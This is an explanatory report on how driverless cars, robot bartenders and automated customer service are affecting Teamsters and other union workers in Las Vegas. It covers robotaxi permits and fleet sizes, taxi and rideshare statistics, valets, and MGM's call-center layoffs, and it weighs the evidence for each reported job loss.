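# The Nevada Teamsters and job losses from AI and automation in Las Vegas

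## Who are the Nevada Teamsters, and what was reported about their jobs?

The Nevada Teamsters are a network of local labor unions with about 30,000 members in construction, transportation and hospitality. They belong to the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, founded in 1903, which has 1.3 million members in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico. In the autumn of 2026, the Nevada Teamsters became an example in the national debate over artificial intelligence and work because they include both construction workers, who benefit when AI data centers are built, and casino staff, whose work AI may take over.

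Much of that attention goes back to *Nevada unions, politicians caught between AI job creation and destruction* (2026), which Reuters published on October 28. The Qatari newspaper Gulf Times reprinted it three days later as *Caught between AI job creation and destruction* (2026), naming Valerie Volcovici as the reporter. Volcovici wrote that driverless cars from Zoox, which Amazon owns, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, are replacing taxis and valets in Las Vegas. Volcovici also wrote that robots are replacing bartenders on the city's casino floors, and that the call center of MGM Resorts, the company behind the Bellagio and the MGM Grand, is cutting hundreds of jobs.

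The support for these claims is uneven. The article gives a number of job losses only for the call center, and it comes from the union. Ross Kinson, the Nevada Teamsters' political director, told Reuters that MGM laid off around 200 workers there in 2025. The article later makes a weaker claim about the cars, that taxi drivers and valets "face pressure" from growing fleets. It describes robot bartenders and touchscreen hotel check-ins as "increasingly common" but doesn't give the number of people put out of work.

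MGM declined to comment but pointed Reuters to a 2023 contract that promises advance notice of job losses due to AI, and health care and severance pay for affected workers. But MGM signed that contract with the Culinary Union, and the casino call-center workers whose job losses Reuters described belong to a different union, the Teamsters. MGM's finance chief, Jonathan Halkyard, had told investors that about 80% of guest interactions "now take place via AI/digital platforms". That category could include an ordinary booking website, and the figure can't be used to calculate how many jobs were lost.

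Displacement is the loss of a job or paid hours because a machine or program now does the work. An MGM call-center agent would be displaced if the company dismissed them because software answers the calls. A valet who keeps the job but gets fewer shifts because guests arrive by robotaxi, a driverless taxi, is also displaced. A bartender who works the same hours while a robot pours drinks across the room is under pressure but has not lost any work so far.

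An at-risk job is one whose tasks a study judges could be automated by some date. Reuters cited an analysis by the consultancy RCG Economics, which found that AI and automation could put up to 92,000 hospitality jobs in southern Nevada at risk by 2035, roughly a third of that workforce. Those 92,000 people will not necessarily be out of work, because an employer may decide that automation costs too much, or may keep the worker and change the job.

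### How the union is organized

A local is a union branch with its own officers and contracts. Teamsters' *Nevada*, the national union's directory page for the state, lists Locals 14, 533, 631 and 2118. Local 986, which has the most at stake in the Reuters story, does not appear there, presumably because it spans several states. According to Teamsters Local 986's *Las Vegas Teamsters Merge into Local 986*, members of an older Las Vegas branch, Local 995, voted in May 2013 to join Local 986. The merger produced a local of more than 17,000 members in six states and Guam.

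Teamsters locals are grouped into joint councils, which Teamsters Local 25 defines as the local unions of a particular city or region. Nevada falls under two. Local 533, which has about 2,500 workers in Reno and northern Nevada according to the Teamsters (2025), organizes with Joint Council 7. Teamsters Joint Council 42 (2026) issues endorsements for southern Nevada, California and Hawaii. The two councils cover about 300,000 workers in total, according to KQED. The southern locals, Teamsters Locals 631, 14 & 986, also issued a single list of endorsements, *2024 General Election Endorsements* (2024).

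"Nevada Teamsters" is therefore the name of an alliance, and Kinson has to find positions that a road paver and a hotel clerk can both accept. This is hard with data centers, because some Nevada unions want more of them and others want a moratorium, as Reynolds reported in *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026). Kinson also works on issues other than technology, and discussed the cost of living in The Nevadan's *Union director warns younger generation might have to work 3 jobs*. Kinson told Reuters that the building trades, the unions of construction workers such as electricians and pipefitters, were getting a lot of work from the AI boom, and that members should also ask, "What is it doing to our jobs?"

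A worker's enforceable protections come from a union contract, a binding agreement between one local and one or more employers on pay, benefits and working conditions. Each contract covers a defined group of jobs, called a bargaining unit. At the Park MGM hotel, for example, the unit covers front desk clerks, head cashiers, rooms controllers, lobby ambassadors and guest service representatives. According to the Teamsters (2026), the unit has 82 workers, who approved a two-year first contract in the spring of 2026. People who work in the same building but in jobs outside the unit have no claim under that contract.

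Workers who vote to unionize can wait months for a contract, as they did at a Las Vegas warehouse of the grocery chain Smith's. *Smith's Food & Drug Centers, Inc. and Kroger Co* (NLRB, 2024), a case record from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections, shows a petition in November 2024 and a vote count in January 2025. Of 135 eligible people, 95 voted for Teamsters Local 14 and 11 voted against, while 13 ballots were challenged. AFSCME Local 4041's *Contract Negotiations for Nevada State Employees* describes the usual next steps, in which a committee of co-workers negotiates a tentative agreement with management and the members then vote on it. The Smith's workers held practice pickets and authorized a strike before they ratified their contract, which the Teamsters (2025) announced in November, ten months after the election.

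### Who represents which workers

Local 986 is the Teamsters local for casino workers. Its *Who We Represent in Las Vegas* lists more than 30 hotels and casinos, along with car-rental companies and American Airlines. The list is somewhat out of date, since it describes the Fontainebleau resort as about to open, and the valets there joined the Teamsters in March 2024 (Teamsters, 2024). It still gives a fair idea of the local's reach along the Strip.

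The bargaining units are often small. At Mandalay Bay, 130 front-desk workers voted to join in May 2026, adding to more than 250 members in valet, horticulture, warehouse and call-center jobs (Teamsters, 2026). At the Rio, one agreement covers 62 desk staff, laborers, warehouse workers and valets (Teamsters Local 986, *Teamsters at Rio Hotel Ratify Strong Contract, Avert Strike*, 2026). The Venetian recognized Local 986 as the union for more than 100 valets and traffic officers (Teamsters Local 986, *Workers at The Venetian Resort Join Teamsters*). The Cosmopolitan's front-desk staff voted 66 to 0 for Local 986 in March 2024 (NLRB, *Nevada Property 1 LLC d/b/a The Cosmopolitan of Las Vegas*, 2024).

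Local 631 has a much more varied membership. Its largest recent contract covers over 2,000 people who build and dismantle trade shows: riggers, carpet installers, decorators, freight handlers and forklift operators. That agreement, which the Teamsters (2026) announced in June, includes protections against automation. The local also represents sanitation workers, including 44 at a plastics recycling plant who joined in 2025 (Teamsters, 2025). Its members at Nevada Ready-Mix drive concrete trucks, and the Teamsters (2023) called their 2023 contract a milestone for the building trades. A construction agreement covers another 350 workers, mostly on road paving (Teamsters, 2021). These are the southern Nevada Teamsters with the most direct interest in new building work.

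Local 14 represents warehouse and distribution workers, mechanics and public employees. Nevada EMRB's *Non-Supervisory*, the state labor board's list of public contracts, lists the local's contracts at the Las Vegas-Clark County Library District and the valley's water district. The list also shows separate Local 14 contracts for blue-collar, clerical and electrical workers in Boulder City.

How the 30,000 members divide among the locals is unclear, because the available counts come from very different years. TDU's *Reform Slate Ousts Teamsters Officials Accused of Sweetheart Deals* (2008) reported 6,500 workers in Local 631, and the Teamsters (2015) reported over 3,500 in Local 14. Local 533's 2,500 brings the total to 12,500, not counting Local 986's Nevada members or any growth since. The Teamsters say they represent nearly 6,000 people at casinos and casino hotels nationwide. Even if all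 of them worked in Las Vegas, they would be at most a fifth of the Nevada Teamsters. So the valets, clerks and call-center agents in the Reuters story are a minority within their own union, which matters for how hard the network as a whole will push for them.

The Teamsters are also a minority inside the casinos. The largest union there, and in Nevada, is Culinary Workers Union Local 226, known as the Culinary Union. It and Bartenders Union Local 165 together represent about 60,000 hospitality workers (Value the Markets, *All major Las Vegas Strip casinos are unionized, defying national trend*). Thousands of Culinary Union members canvass for candidates, and the union's latest five-year contracts raise pay by 32%, Fortune (2025) reported. The union has its own officers and makes its own endorsements, which it published under the name of its secretary-treasurer, Ted Pappageorge (Culinary Union,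 2026). Its relations with the Teamsters are close enough that Pappageorge, Kinson and Local 631's leader, Tommy Blitsch, are all listed as vice presidents of the state's union federation in Nevada State AFL-CIO's *2026 Primary Election Endorsements* (2026).

Workers at a single resort can belong to different unions, depending on their department. In May 2020, Aria Resort & Casino (2020), an MGM property, sent officials a pandemic layoff notice that listed the union covering each department. The Culinary Union covered housekeeping, laundry and most food service, and Bartenders Local 165 covered bars, restaurants and banquets. The Operating Engineers covered facilities and slot machines. Teamsters Local 986 covered the front desk, the warehouse, the call center, horticulture and laborers. Robot bartenders are therefore a threat to members of the bartenders' union, although Reuters included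 them in a story about the Teamsters, who do not represent Aria's bartenders.

Taxi drivers are a similar case. United Steelworkers' *Ground Transportation in Las Vegas* lists members at seven cab companies, including Western Cab and Whittlesea Blue, and lists four more companies (Yellow, Checker, Star and Henderson) under the Industrial, Technical and Professional Employees Union, or ITPEU. The trade was once heavily unionized. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Steelworkers to represent Western Cab drivers in contract talks* reported that the Steelworkers represented more than 3,000 employees before Western Cab's 280 drivers joined. At Yellow Checker Star, over 1,200 of 1,703 drivers belonged to ITPEU's Local 4873 when they went on strike in March 2013, People's World reported. After sixty days they won a larger share of the metered fares, according to OPEIU (2013), the local's parent union. These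 records are old, and although they show which unions organized the drivers, they don't show how many drivers still work under a union contract.

Las Vegas Sun's *Teamsters contract signed* (2002) reported a first contract for 230 limousine drivers represented by Teamsters Local 995, which later merged into Local 986. Local 986's current list of employers includes no taxi or limousine companies. Most Uber and Lyft drivers have no union contract because the companies treat them as independent contractors, and federal labor law gives only employees the right to bargain collectively.

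| Job | Union | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Casino valet | Teamsters Local 986 | Robotaxis |
| Casino call-center agent | Teamsters Local 986 | Automated customer service |
| Hotel front-desk clerk | Teamsters Local 986 | Touchscreen check-in |
| Casino bartender | Bartenders Local 165, allied with the Culinary Union | Robot bartenders |
| Taxi driver | United Steelworkers or ITPEU, depending on the company | Robotaxis |
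| Rideshare driver | Mostly none | Robotaxis |

Larry Goldfinger, the valet in the Reuters story, is 63 and has parked cars at Strip casinos for nearly three decades, with another ten years in Las Vegas hospitality before or during that time. Reuters found Goldfinger and other Teamsters canvassing in the desert heat for candidates they expected to protect workers from AI. Goldfinger worried about colleagues in their thirties, who may not be able to raise a family on the job as Goldfinger did, and about the city's trade, because tourists are used to trained staff and may find an automated resort less welcoming. Goldfinger did not describe losing work to a machine. "We are not against the changes," the valet told Reuters, and asked only that workers be "involved in how it's changing."

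## How far have driverless cars replaced taxi drivers and valets?

The evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that driverless cars were putting pressure on drivers in Las Vegas, but there was little sign that they had replaced them outright. Four companies had won approval to sell driverless rides but had put only a small part of their permitted fleet on the road. Taxi revenue was falling before the first robotaxi service opened, and the only reported layoff of casino valets also came before then. The clearest complaints come from Uber and Lyft drivers.

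### How the services arrived

Zoox came first, opening its Las Vegas service to the public in September 2025 after two years of testing in the city, The Nevada Independent reported. The rides were free because the company had no permission to charge, and it could run up to 65 cars, according to *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026). In July 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA), the state regulator that grants robotaxi permits, raised the limit to 100 cars and allowed paid rides.

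Zoox also needed federal permission because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and so does not meet several national safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration granted a two-year exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles nationwide, and Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas on August 10. Its rides cost more than a standard UberX ride, according to Gioino.

Waymo began fully driverless rides in Las Vegas in July 2026, according to KNPR's *Arts District street closure, Waymo goes driverless, & park staff unionize* (2026). The service opened to the public on September 14. Zoltek (2026) reported in *Waymo launches driverless taxi service in Las Vegas* that it covers "24 miles" of the metropolitan area, presumably square miles.

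Waymo has since stopped using freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company could show that they respond reliably to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said it had voluntarily paused freeway driving in every market, according to Focal News' *California DMV Grounds Waymo Freeway Rides as Robotaxis Multiply in Southern Nevada* (2026). For now, Las Vegas passengers who want to cross the valley by freeway need a human driver or their own car.

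Uber's service developed more slowly. Its partner is Motional, a self-driving company majority-owned by Hyundai. The two began a ride-hailing pilot in Las Vegas in 2022 and relaunched it on March 13, 2026, with pickup points that included the rideshare zones at Resorts World and Encore (Motional, 2026). A human operator still sat behind the wheel until the companies ended that practice on December 2.

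A passenger who orders an UberX or Uber Comfort ride may now get a driverless Motional car at no extra cost, but can refuse it and wait for a human driver. Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that the cars served places including the Strip, downtown and the Town Square shopping area, but not the airport. Zoox's cars had joined the Uber app on November 16.

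Tesla has the largest allowance but had not opened a commercial service by December 2, when Modern Robotics still described the service as a plan. In the summer it received an interim permit for ten cars, which had to stay on an approved corridor along the Strip, under human supervision and at no more than 45 miles an hour. Gioino reported that Tesla was hiring in Las Vegas and spending $3.1 million to refit a 37,000-square-foot building in the southwest of the valley.

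The same article also put Waymo in that category, although Waymo had been carrying the public since September. The classification may depend on whether Waymo charges for its rides, which the launch reports don't make clear. This matters little to taxi drivers, who lose the fare even if the passenger rides for free.

### How a robotaxi permit works

To sell driverless rides in Nevada, a company needs a permit as an autonomous vehicle network company, a category the state created in chapter 706B of its statutes. The process starts with an application and a public notice. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) for Waymo, dated June 16, gave people with "a direct and substantial interest" until July 16 to file a protest. A cab company or union could protest if it showed such an interest.

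NTA staff then investigate, and the commissioners vote at a public meeting. On August 20, the commissioners unanimously approved applications from Waymo, Tesla and Aviari Services.

An approved company still needs a permit before it can put cars on the road. According to the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA, 2026), its staff issue the permit only after verifying that the company meets the conditions. The company must document vehicle inspections, carry insurance, submit its rates and provide information about its app. It must also follow rules on accessibility and discrimination, report crashes, and give first responders a 24-hour emergency contact. None of the conditions in the NTA's announcement concerns the effect on human drivers.

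The permits also limit the three companies to Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, and to the driving conditions that the NTA has approved for their cars. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include road types and speeds. A company needs the NTA's approval to change them or to move the boundary of its service area. The NTA's account of the orders does not support a report, relayed in Engadget's *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service*, that Tesla could expand across the state just by notifying the agency.

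Harry Reid International Airport lies inside the approved area, but companies also need permission from the Clark County Department of Aviation to serve it. This is the county's main source of control over robotaxis. A county spokesperson told Gioino that Clark County does not authorize robotaxis on its roads but is "directly impacted" by them, and named the fire department, business licensing and the airport as examples. The airport rule gives taxi drivers significant protection while it lasts, because visitors who land without a car need a ride to their hotel.

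The fleet cap applies for the first 12 months after the NTA issues a permit. A separate rule requires the company to start service within 120 days of that date. Even if the NTA had issued Tesla's permit on the day of the vote, Tesla would have had until December 18 to start, so it did not break the rule by having no commercial service in early December.

Taxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, have a different regulator. The Nevada Taxicab Authority controls their number through medallions, the licenses that each cab must carry, while the NTA oversees cabs in the rest of the state. There were 3,530 medallions in June 2026, the same as in August 2025, while another state agency approved about twice that many robotaxis.

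### Cars allowed and cars running

The August 20 approvals let Tesla run up to 5,000 cars and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, for a total of 7,000. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) identifies Aviari as a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber. Engadget reported that Uber plans to operate its 1,000 cars with Zoox and Motional.

Press coverage has also put the total at 8,000, most likely because Uber and Aviari were counted as two permit holders with 1,000 cars each. Zoox's earlier permit adds only 100 cars, so it cannot account for the gap.

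| Company | Most cars allowed in the first year | Cars known to carry passengers | Service in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 100 (limit set in July 2026) | About 50 in August | Paid rides since August 10 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | Unknown | Open to the public since September 14 |
| Aviari (Uber) | 1,000 | Fewer than two dozen Motional cars in December | Driverless Motional rides since December 2 |
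| Tesla | 5,000 | None in commercial service | Planned |

The count of Motional cars is less reliable than the others because it comes from an automated news summary, AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026). It is consistent with TechCrunch's report, which Modern Robotics cited, that the fleet would start small. Together, Zoox and Motional had perhaps 75 cars in service. Waymo's fleet could raise the total considerably, but even if Waymo had already reached its limit, more than 80% of the 7,000 approved cars would not be in service.

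The approvals show how many cars the state will allow, but they are a poor guide to how many drivers have lost work, because the companies do not expect to reach their limits soon. Tesla told the NTA that 5,000 cars was a maximum and that it would be "extremely happy" to have 2,500 in Nevada by 2027, according to Engadget. Industry sources quoted by TechCrunch did not expect any company to reach its limit in 2027.

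### Zoox's passengers and the taxi trade

Zoox is the only company with enough published data for a rough comparison with taxis. It told Fortune, where Gioino's article appeared, that it had carried nearly a million riders for free in Las Vegas. The free service lasted about eleven months, from September 10, 2025 to August 10, 2026, or 334 days:

1,000,000 riders ÷ 334 days ≈ 3,000 riders a day.

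Taxi statistics, however, count trips rather than riders, so comparing Zoox's riders directly with taxi trips would exaggerate Zoox's share. If each Zoox ride carried an average of two people, 3,000 riders a day would mean about 1,500 trips.

Gioino also mentioned reports of 350,000 Zoox rides along the Strip, which would be a lower rate of about 1,050 rides a day over the same 334 days. For both figures to be right, each ride would have carried nearly three people on average, which is high but possible for groups of tourists. Or the 350,000 may be an older total that Zoox had passed by August.

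The taxi figures in this comparison come from the Nevada Taxicab Authority's *August 2025 Statistics* (2025) and its reports for September, November and December 2025.

| Month | Taxi trips | Change from a year earlier | Trips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,046,156 | −4.41% | 33,700 |
| September 2025 | 1,124,558 | −1.68% | 37,500 |
| November 2025 | 956,125 | +0.80% | 31,900 |
| December 2025 | 986,715 | −4.30% | 31,800 |

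Across these four months, taxis made about 33,700 trips a day. Zoox's 1,050 to 1,500 daily trips were between 3% and 4.5% of that. Based on the ridership figure, the share could be at most about 9%, if every Zoox passenger had traveled alone.

The loss to taxi drivers must be smaller than these percentages, which describe the size of Zoox's service. Some passengers would otherwise have called an Uber, walked or taken a bus, and some probably rode only because the trip was free and the vehicle was a novelty. Since August 10, Zoox has charged more than the price of an UberX, which may have reduced demand, so its total for the free period can't be used to estimate its ridership since then.

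The roughly 3,100 cabs in service make 33,700 trips a day, or about 11 per cab. If all of Zoox's passengers had come from taxis, its trips would equal the daily work of about 95 to 135 cabs. That would be a real loss for the drivers concerned, but it is around 3% to 4% of the fleet.

If 7,000 robotaxis each carried as many passengers as Zoox's cars do now, they would make between 70,000 and 147,000 trips a day, two to four times the current taxi trade. This range is based on Zoox's 1,050 daily rides, which amount to about 21 per car with 50 cars in service, or about 10 per car if the reports of a 100-car fleet are correct. Taxi customers alone could not fill that many trips, so the companies would have to take passengers from Uber and Lyft drivers, persuade people to leave their own cars at home, or create new demand with lower prices. The estimate assumes that thousands of cars could stay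 as busy as a few dozen on the Strip.

### What has happened to taxi work

The monthly taxi figures show no clear change when Zoox opened. Trips were down 4.41% in August 2025, the month before it opened. They fell by less in September, rose slightly in November and fell again in December by about the same percentage as in August. Month-to-month changes of this size are as large as Zoox's entire service, so Zoox could have taken some trips from taxis without a visible effect on the figures.

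Revenue is better evidence that the trouble started earlier. The Taxicab Authority's August report shows taxi revenue for the year to date already down 8.86%. One obvious cause is fewer visitors. Travel Nevada's *DTF 2025 Q3* (2025) records 8.3% fewer visitors to Clark County in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Taxi trips fell by less than that in August and September.

More recent figures on drivers are slightly worse. The Nevada Taxicab Authority's *March 2026 Statistics* (2026) lists 4,671 active taxi drivers in the first quarter, almost unchanged from 4,682 a year before. The authority's *June 2026 Statistics* (2026) shows a larger year-on-year decline in the second quarter, from 4,754 to 4,556, or about 4%. Cabs in service fell by 2%, from 3,163 to 3,100, and new applicants for driving permits fell from 247 to 215.

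The number of active drivers fell by 198 in a year, but the statistics do not record why people left. Some may have retired or moved to another job because tourism was weak. Robotaxis can explain only a limited part of the loss, because at the end of June 2026 Zoox was still the only fully driverless service open to the public, and its fleet was capped at 65 cars. The autumn figures will be a much better test of their effect, since they will cover the period after Waymo's launch and the start of paid Zoox rides.

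Payroll data provide little further evidence. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026) series shows 4,000 taxi and limousine jobs in Nevada in each of the last three months of 2025 and 3,900 in January and February 2026. The series is rounded to the nearest hundred and not seasonally adjusted, so the drop of 100 between December and January could be an ordinary winter dip.

It also covers the whole state and counts only employees. Some Las Vegas drivers lease their cabs from the company, and the Taxicab Authority's count of lease decals rose from 1,743 to 2,128 in the year to December 2025. The authority cautions that the number of decals does not equal the number of leases. Still, if more drivers are leasing, payroll jobs could fall even if no one stopped driving.

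A pilot program that lets passengers book a regular taxi with a licensed driver through a rideshare app could also hide losses. The Nevada Taxicab Authority (2026) extended the program to October 31, 2026. Any customers that taxis gained through the apps would offset some of those they lost to robotaxis, and the total number of trips would show only the difference.

The arrival of Uber and Lyft in 2015 gives a sense of what large-scale displacement looks like in these statistics. Las Vegas cabs made just over 1.6 million trips in November 2016, nearly 20% fewer than a year earlier, according to KNPR's *Taxi Ridership On The Decline As Riders Opt For Uber, Lyft* (2016). The Nevada Independent's *Where are Las Vegas taxi drivers a decade after Uber and Lyft* reported that annual trips fell from nearly 28 million in 2014 to about 13 million in 2024.

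That is a loss of about 41,000 trips a day, nearly 30 times even the estimate of 1,500 for Zoox. Rideshare companies may not have caused all of it, since the pandemic and other changes came in the same decade. But the drop in late 2016 was immediate and clear, and there is no similar drop in the taxi figures for the months after Zoox opened.

Taxi driving had already declined for older drivers before robotaxis came. Mike Bailin told The Nevada Independent that he started driving a cab in 1992, after working four jobs at once and barely making ends meet. "It changed our whole life," said Bailin, whose wife and four children went on to earn advanced degrees. New drivers today join a business with less than half as many trips as it once had.

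### Rideshare drivers are more exposed

Uber and Lyft drivers compete with robotaxis more directly than cab drivers do, especially now that the cars are on the Uber app. If a passenger requests an UberX and accepts a Motional car instead, a human driver loses a paid trip. A tourist who boards a free Zoox vehicle on a whim may not have planned to pay for a ride.

The number of such trips is still small. If 24 Motional cars each made 21 trips a day, the higher of the two estimates for Zoox, they would take about 500 daily trips from Uber drivers. The fleet may be less busy at first, and passengers can decline a robotaxi.

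Rideshare drivers are paid by the trip, so when driverless cars take some of their passengers, they wait longer between trips and earn less for the same time on the road, until some give up driving. They rarely receive a layoff notice, and official job counts would miss most of this loss because contractors are not on a payroll.

In November 2026, Las Vegas rideshare driver Michael-Colin Reed said of each robotaxi ride that "somebody is losing out," Focal News reported. He said that ridership had dipped and that drivers were under pressure because fares had not kept up with inflation, robotaxis had taken part of the market, and passengers cannot tip a driverless car.

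Reed's account is credible as a description of one driver's work, but it includes no figures for trips or earnings before and after the launches. It also mixes losses from robotaxis with losses from fares that lag behind inflation, which would reduce a driver's real income even without robotaxis. When a passenger chooses a driverless car, the driver loses both the fare and the tip.

When Zoox opened, Arjun Lal, an Uber and Lyft driver and a leader in the Justice for App Workers coalition, told The Nevada Independent that losing drivers to autonomous vehicles could hurt the local economy because a robotaxi's revenue goes to wherever its company is located. Zoox is based in Foster City, California, while drivers who live in Las Vegas spend much of their income there. The argument is reasonable, although Uber and Lyft also send their share of each fare out of the state, and robotaxi companies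 pay some local wages.

Quartz reported on a 2026 study by Gridwise Analytics, a company that tracks rideshare drivers' earnings. In five metropolitan areas that have had robotaxis for longer than Las Vegas, drivers completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. A driver who used to complete 80 trips in a 40-hour week would complete about four fewer.

The finding supports what drivers like Reed report, but it does not establish that robotaxis were the cause. Trips per hour also fall when more people sign up to drive or fewer passengers travel. A stronger test would compare these cities with similar ones that had no robotaxis over the same period. The result also can't be applied directly to Las Vegas, where visitors make up much of the demand and most of the robotaxi services are only a few months old.

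In Atlanta, where Waymo started in June 2025, the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its drivers have reported lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026) described the union's request for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, which would pay for job training and grants for displaced drivers. Because the union is campaigning for the fee, its drivers' reports need checking against trip data. They show changes in the same direction as the Gridwise figures, and they describe the effects one would expect to see first in Las Vegas.

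For now, human drivers have some protection because robotaxis do not make every kind of trip. Motional does not serve the airport, and Waymo has paused its use of freeways. Longer trips generally bring higher fares, so drivers may be keeping some of their better-paid work while they lose short rides along the Strip. Regulators and the companies could lift these limits quickly.

### Why valets are a different case

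A valet's work depends on how many guests arrive in a car that needs parking. Guests who come by taxi or Uber get out at the entrance or in a rideshare zone, so the valet's workload stays the same if they switch to a robotaxi. Valets lose work only when a guest who would have driven to the casino takes a robotaxi instead.

A robotaxi fleet could take a lot of business from Uber drivers before it had much effect on a hotel's valets, who only park cars for guests who drive. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 guests arrive at a hotel in a day. Six hundred come by taxi or rideshare, and 400 drive, of whom 100 use the valet. If half of the taxi and rideshare passengers switch to robotaxis, the valets still park 100 cars. If one in ten of the guests who drive leaves the car at home, the valets can expect to park about 90.

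Visitors who fly in could make that switch by not renting a car, if they expect to get around easily without one. Local residents could make it by taking a robotaxi to dinner or a show instead of driving. Both groups could already use Uber for this, and robotaxi prices so far give them little new reason to change, since Zoox costs more than an UberX and Motional costs the same. The restrictions on airport service also make it harder for arriving visitors to replace a rental car.

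The long-term risk is greater. If robotaxis became much cheaper than parking or renting a car, casinos would have fewer cars to park and need fewer valets on each shift. This would affect the Teamsters more directly than the loss of taxi trips, because many of the valets are Teamsters members.

The one specific report of valet layoffs does not fit Reuters's claim that robotaxis are replacing valets, because it came four months before Zoox opened its robotaxi service to the public. In May 2025, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *What's behind all the recent layoffs at Las Vegas casinos?* (2025) said MGM had reportedly laid off the valets at one of its less expensive properties. The newspaper did not name the property, so it is unclear whether those valets were Teamsters.

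The Review-Journal attributed the wider round of casino job cuts to several causes, including weaker visitor numbers, higher labor costs and pressure from shareholders. It also listed automation and digital services, but linked them to in-person jobs generally. A casino can reduce valet work without new technology, for example by raising the price of valet parking, shortening the valet stand's hours or sending guests to a self-parking garage. Each of these would leave valets with fewer cars to park, so a count of lost valet jobs would be little evidence of automation without knowing which of them had happened.

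### The jobs that robotaxi companies create

Driverless cars still need workers to clean them between passengers, repair them and answer when a rider calls for help. Focal News reported that Bryant Walker Smith, who studies driving automation, named remote support agents and maintenance workers as examples of jobs the industry creates. Motional's remote staff can advise a car to avoid a particular road, but they do not steer it, according to AiSeek.

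Landymore (2026) reported in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that former Lyft drivers were cleaning and servicing Waymo's robotaxis. This work may suit drivers who want regular shifts, but it is less attractive to those who took up rideshare driving to choose their own hours. Cleaners also do not receive tips from passengers.

The new jobs are unlikely to match the old ones in number. In the Taxicab Authority's June figures, Las Vegas had about three active drivers for every two cabs in service. To replace those jobs one for one, a robotaxi company would have to employ about three cleaners, mechanics and support staff for every two cars, which would leave it little financial reason to remove the driver. This report has no figure for how many local workers Zoox, Waymo and Motional employ per car. Tesla began hiring in Las Vegas before it had a commercial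 service to staff.

For a union, the new jobs have an advantage over rideshare driving because people who clean or repair robotaxis as employees can bargain collectively. These workers also come together at the depots where the cars charge and park, where an organizer can find them.

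## What happened at MGM's call center?

MGM appears to have cut call center staff at least twice, by about 130 positions in spring 2024 and, according to the Teamsters, around 200 workers in 2025. Automated service probably reduced the need for agents, but MGM has not said by how much, and it had other reasons to save on labor. The claim that 80% of guest interactions go through "AI/digital platforms" resembles an earlier remark by MGM's chief executive, in which AI was only a small part of the total.

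### Two rounds of cuts

The figure of 130 comes from *MGM Resorts Ends Concierge Desks at 6 Vegas Properties*, a casino news article about a different group of workers. It mentions in passing that MGM eliminated the contact center positions, which were in the room reservations department, "last April and May". The article reports events of late April 2025 as recent, so the cuts must date from April and May 2024.

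Ross Kinson's figure of around 200 is for 2025. If both dates are right, these were separate rounds of layoffs totaling about 330 jobs, which would fit Reuters's phrase "hundreds of jobs". But Reuters gave no month for the 2025 layoffs, and Kinson's round number, recalled a year later, could include some of the earlier cuts. The total could be from about 200 to 330.

A layoff of 200 people in early 2025 would probably have made the news. In a review of recent casino layoffs that May, the Las Vegas Review-Journal mentioned reductions in MGM's call centers but gave no number. Kinson's 200 may have left later in the year, or in groups too small to attract attention. Vegas Starfish, a local influencer whom several laid-off MGM employees had contacted, wrote in April of "quiet rounds of layoffs taking place every couple of weeks".

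Federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. No notice for MGM's call center in 2024 or 2025 has surfaced, but that doesn't rule out layoffs, because MGM may not have needed to file one. A layoff of fewer than 500 people generally requires notice only if it removes at least 50 workers and a third of the staff at one site, although closing a whole unit can also require notice. MGM had more than 800 customer support agents in late 2024, according to Hospitality Technology's *Case Study* (2024). If they all worked at one site, 200 layoffs would be about a quarter of them, below the one-third threshold.

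### Whether the workers were Teamsters

Reuters reported that Local 986 had been losing call-center workers at casinos to AI, so at least some of the lost jobs were probably union jobs. It is less clear whether the 130 reservations jobs were, because MGM's call-center jobs did not all have the same union representation.

MGM's pandemic layoff notices partly show which call center workers Local 986 covered. The notices for Aria (MGM Resorts International, 2020) and Mandalay Bay (Mandalay Bay, 2020) both listed a call center under the local. Another notice, for the subsidiary MGM Resorts International Operations (MGM Resorts International, 2020), listed warehouse workers, drivers and dispatchers under Local 986, but not a call center. An agent who took guest requests at Mandalay Bay could therefore be a Teamster, while an agent who booked rooms for the subsidiary might have no union.

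All 13 eligible workers at the same subsidiary voted for Local 986 in a March 2025 union election, and the local became their certified representative in August, according to NLRB's *MGM Resorts International Operations, Inc* (2025). The unit consists of "representative sales services and quality coach employees". Those titles would suit a reservations center, where coaches review agents' calls, but the record does not describe the work. If these workers were call-center employees, some of the center's staff were still joining the union in the year of the layoffs.

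Union membership can change how a layoff affects a worker. MGM explained in its 2020 notices that employees without a union contract had no right to "bump" a colleague, which usually means taking the job of someone with less seniority. The Review-Journal reported in 2025 that casinos tended to cut managers and supervisors because union members had contractual protections. The loss of 200 Teamsters would be a large exception to that pattern, so it would be useful to know how many of Kinson's 200 were in a bargaining unit.

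### How automated service reduces call-center work

A call center schedules its agents by forecasting how many calls will arrive each hour and how long each will take. Automation saves labor if it prevents calls, handles them without an agent or makes them shorter.

Online booking reduces the number of calls. A guest picks dates on a website or app, the software checks which rooms are free, and the guest pays. Hotels have sold rooms this way for decades, and it requires neither an agent nor AI. Each time a guest books online instead of by phone, agents have one fewer call to handle, which would have taken several minutes.

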